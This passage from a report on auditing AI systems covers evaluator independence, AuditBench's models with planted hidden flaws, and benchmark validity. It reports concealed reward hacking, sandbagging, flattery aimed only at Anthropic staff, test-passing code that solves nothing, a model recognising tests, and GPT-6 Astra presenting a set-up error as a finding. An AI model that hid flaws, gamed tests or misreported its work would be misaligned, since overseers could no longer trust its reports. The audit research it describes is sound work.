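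Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, worries about companies that test models only to reassure the public, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

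They could both be right, because how much harm minimum compliance does depends on what the minimum is. If the law requires a documented monitoring procedure, a company that does the minimum will write one. That company would need monitoring that can withstand a test if the law instead required an outsider to try to get a misbehaving model past it. California's September laws leave much of this to standards that the agency and the auditing industry have yet to choose.

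### Evaluators who want to be let back in

An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may lose both the client and access to the models. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

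This pressure can affect what auditors examine as well as what they report. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator who wants to be invited back might choose to check whether the company followed its release procedure, which is unlikely to embarrass anyone, rather than whether the procedure would prevent the release of a dangerous model.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have, which would make it harder for companies to reward the most lenient evaluator.

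Other proposals would change who pays for evaluations. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, which Anthropic has also endorsed. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

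Pooled money would remove one reason for leniency, as it probably did in Gujarat, but a court had already ordered the Gujarat plants to have audits. An AI company with no such duty could contribute to the pool and still refuse to admit an evaluator it disliked. California's experts come closer to solving this problem. They suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, and they would require companies to give enough access. They also propose a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing project rather than to evaluators.

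Public auditors can do some testing without an invitation from the developer. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. But an auditor who signs up as an ordinary user can test only what the public can use, and would learn nothing about an unreleased model or how the company monitors it.

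## Can AI systems be tested more directly than public services?

An AI model is a set of files on a computer, so an auditor can test it in ways that wouldn't be possible with a hospital ward or a guardian. For example, the auditor can run the same case many times and change a single detail, whereas a ward can't treat a patient again from the same starting condition. New York City's bias audits compare the men who applied for a job with the women who applied, and the two groups may differ in more than sex. An auditor with access to the hiring tool could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores.

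Repeated testing also reveals rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. An inspector who spends one day a year in a care home is very unlikely to see a problem that occurs on one shift in 1,000.

Copying a model makes it easier to check the auditors. When Gujarat's engineers repeated a reading, the plant's emissions could have changed since the auditor's visit. Two auditors with identical copies of a model test the same system, and enough repeated runs will average out the chance variation in its answers. Auditors can also examine the calculations inside a model, or give it problems with known answers, as laboratories do with DNA software.

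### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

Researchers have used these advantages to measure how much an audit misses, which is almost impossible in public services. They plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a language model that they had trained to conceal its aim of reward hacking. Reward hacking is the AI version of gaming, in which a model pursues a high score in training instead of what its trainers wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

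The success of such a search can depend on how much access auditors have to the models. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues and cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could use the models but not look inside them failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

When an inspector reports no problems at a care home, either the home is fine or the inspector missed something, and outsiders usually can't tell which. A second inspector helps only partly, because both can miss the same thing. If someone plants a flaw on purpose, they know it is there, so the share of searches that find it directly measures how good the audit is. Nobody could run this test in a care home, because it would mean deliberately harming residents, for example by having staff starve one to see whether inspectors notice.

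### Fifty-six models with known flaws

Four teams searching for one flaw can't show how well audits work in general, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. To get around both problems, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of a language model. Each has one of 14 flaws, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained each version not to disclose its flaw, using one of two methods.

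The auditor was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. It questioned each flawed model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the flaw. An audit succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in all.

| What the auditor could do besides chat with the model | Audits that found the flaw |
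|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Read reports of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts for the three most successful tools. Without that model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

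The five tools for looking inside the models were of limited help. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training.

One of the planted flaws shows why thousands of tests may not be enough. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor could have sent it a million requests from ordinary users and found nothing wrong. Auditors rarely caught the flaw by chat alone. But when they had the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, auditors found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

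Auditors also missed flaws when they had the evidence. Some read reports that a model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was its planted flaw, but mistook this for flattery. Auditors who read such reports asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as those who didn't, and half of the auditors with reports used those questions to pursue ideas from them. An inspector with a long checklist may similarly ask fewer independent questions.

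### What a clean result is worth

Once we have measured how often an auditor finds serious hidden flaws, we can work out how likely a model that passes is to have one. Suppose that 20% of models have such a flaw, the same proportion as the poor providers in the earlier example, and that the auditor never flags a sound model. If the auditor finds 58% of the flaws, about 9.5% of the models that pass will still have one.

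The result depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. On the easiest group of models, the best tool found 87% of flaws, which would leave about 3% of passing models with a flaw. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. At 22%, roughly 16% of passing models would have a flaw, which is hardly better than the record check, where 18% of the providers that passed were poor.

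These figures overstate the audits' usefulness in one respect. AuditBench would count an audit as a success even if nine of its ten accusations were false, but such an audit would not be much use to a regulator. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. The comparison between groups of models is therefore more informative than any single rate.

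### From planted flaws to natural ones

A high success rate on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with brief extra training on one narrow subject. They cite research by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small part of the model in easily interpreted ways. A flaw that developed gradually from many sources might be more spread out and harder to find.

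The same 14 flaws were much harder to find in models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. If the training method matters that much, a flaw that nobody trained in deliberately may not be as easy to find as a planted one. The auditors also knew that there was a flaw, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know this and may stop looking sooner.

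Some natural flaws should be easier to find, however, because the researchers had worked to stop their models from revealing their flaws. A model that flatters everybody, and has not been trained to hide it, will also do so during an audit.

Planted flaws are therefore better at exposing weak auditors than at certifying strong ones. An auditor who can't find a simple planted flaw shouldn't be reassuring the public about natural ones. A regulator could send each auditor several models, some with planted flaws and some without, and record missed flaws and false alarms. This would test AI auditors much as the back-checks tested auditors in Gujarat, but against a known answer instead of a second reading. The developer would have to cooperate, since outsiders can't normally retrain its models.

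### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Most tests of AI models measure abilities, not hidden flaws. Developers and researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A benchmark's construct validity is how well it measures what it is named for. For example, a multiple-choice test of "medical skill" may not measure whether a model notices that a patient has left something out.

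OpenAI's GDPval shows that direct tests of AI systems are hard to get right. Hundreds of experts helped write its realistic tasks, which come from a wide range of jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that. Another reason, according to Brand and Burnham's review of GDPval and two similar benchmarks, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), is that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, while people at work often have to find out what the task is.

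A score can also depend on the software around the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% and 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Headlines usually give only one of a model's two scores, though both are accurate. The higher score is a better guide for customers who will use OpenAI's software, and the lower one is fairer for comparing models.

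A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Checks on benchmarks can go wrong too

One way to check a benchmark is to edit its questions. If an edit changes only the layout or wording, a model's score should stay about the same. If an edit changes the point of the question, the score should usually move. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small models and summarised each result as a ratio:

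ratio = change in score after edits to the point of the question ÷ change in score after edits to layout or wording

The ratio divides the score change from edits to a question's meaning by the score change from layout or wording edits, whichever is larger. The bottom figure is never allowed below 0.01, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose that edits to meaning move the score by 0.10 and edits to layout or wording move it by 0.05, giving a ratio of 2. If a programming mistake stops the layout and wording edits from reaching the model, their measured effect is zero. The bottom figure then becomes 0.01 and the ratio rises to 10, so the benchmark seems five times better only because half the check didn't run.

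Li and colleagues made a mistake of this kind. Part of their program built its own version of each question and ignored changes to the labels on the answer options. On two benchmarks, none of those changes appeared in the questions, although a check of a different part of the program had suggested that nearly all of them did. While fixing this, they introduced a new fault that made some effects come out as exactly zero, and they noticed it only because they looked at the underlying probabilities.

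The researchers also found that their own program for finding the answer in a model's free-form reply could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark, and it counted the rest as wrong. They describe a statistical error as well, in which treating the original and edited questions as unrelated samples makes the results look less certain than they are.

The last problem would remain even if the code were perfect. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when an edit changes a person's social group. A low ratio could therefore mean either that the benchmark is broken or that the model is fair.

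None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose. This isn't evidence about the benchmarks, because two of the checks were not yet in place and no combination could have passed. The study covers only one team's mistakes, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But nobody could have spotted them from the final figures alone, and rerunning the same program would have given the same wrong answer. Software tests can be repeated exactly, which is one of their great advantages, but a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing.

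### Two models that tied on an index

A comparison from November 2026 shows how far a benchmark score can be from the quality of actual work. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of it. Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard. A manager who relied on the index could not have known that even the top two models would fall short.

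*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on earlier models, explains the grading of tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders have a list of what they would look for in an employee's work, and the score is the share of those things that the model got right. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%, and a manager would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision.

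In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. In its report, GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The report would have passed a check for a method, results and a conclusion, but a researcher who knew how such experiments work could see that the finding came from an error in the set-up.

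The index did identify the strongest of the earlier models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led Epoch's graded tasks, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that they also had the two highest index scores, 166 and 164. But the similar scores hid different strengths, since GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics while Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

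Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. Mowshowitz, a commentator relying largely on other users' reports, similarly thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Models that tie on the index can also perform differently on a particular kind of work. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison isn't quite even, because Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate on a benchmark of legal work was more than twice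 Fable's. Epoch graded the kind of work it does itself, so its result is close to a direct test for a research group but still a proxy for a law firm.

### Partial credit and quiet failures

An average score can look respectable when hardly any of the work is usable. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test with 91 tasks based on long office projects. Claude Fable 5 met more of the graders' criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. A similar gap would appear if a model had an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, since it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time.

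Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to see. Weaker ones missed whole files or produced something unusable, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several documents. As models improve, graders will need more time and knowledge to catch the mistakes.

Hand grading is already expensive, and an AI model could do it for less, but it might mistake an error for a finding, as GPT-6 Astra did in its own experiment. Mowshowitz also thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. AuditBench could safely use an AI judge because the judge only had to compare each guess with a known answer. People who grade open-ended work also disagree with each other, as legal aid's reviewers did, but training a model against their grades would cost a developer much more than training it against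 an AI grader's.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Human graders compare the AI's work with a paid professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and newer models do substantially better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

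### Faults outside the model

A hospital or bank connects an AI model to its own records, other software and staff, and any of those connections can fail. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots hadn't been trained to handle the resulting errors. In aviation, auditors must test the whole system to find faults in how its parts work together.

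AI auditors seldom examine the full system. Davis and colleagues cite a study by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% applied to the full system. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that looked at how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The search ended in late 2024, so it doesn't cover newer work on AI agents.

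Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. The model could be right every time in tests and still harm patients because the hospital's software doesn't send it their allergy records. Engineers can find that fault by testing the complete system with invented patient records. They are less likely to find out in advance that tired doctors will start accepting the suggestions without reading them.

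### Which kinds of quality an auditor can test directly

Direct tests work best when the right answer can be known beforehand, as in reading a DNA mixture, doing a calculation or treating two identical CVs alike. The auditor still has to keep the questions private, since developers sometimes train models to do well on a known benchmark. Even then, passing a test doesn't fully prove that the work is good. One of the flaws planted in AuditBench's models was writing software that gave the expected answers to the test cases without solving the problem.

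Dangerous abilities are easier to confirm than to rule out. A model that gives working instructions for a cyberattack once has shown that it can, but even if it refuses 10,000 times, somebody may still find a prompt that works. Auditors can make a failure to find flaws more convincing by reporting how often the same search found flaws planted on purpose, though natural flaws may be harder to find.

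Open-ended work, such as legal advice or a research plan, still needs graders who know the subject, but AI makes the grading easier to organise. Several systems can answer the same client's question, and the grader can mark the answers without knowing which system or solicitor wrote each one. The solicitors who assessed legal aid providers in the 1990s had to compare work on different cases and knew whose work they were reading.

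An auditor can learn whether an AI system makes people better off only by studying its use. An AI adviser might give correct advice about eviction in every test because the test writers knew to include the date of the landlord's notice. A real tenant may leave the date out, not knowing that it matters. To find out whether the adviser helps tenants, someone has to follow up with them and count how many kept their homes.
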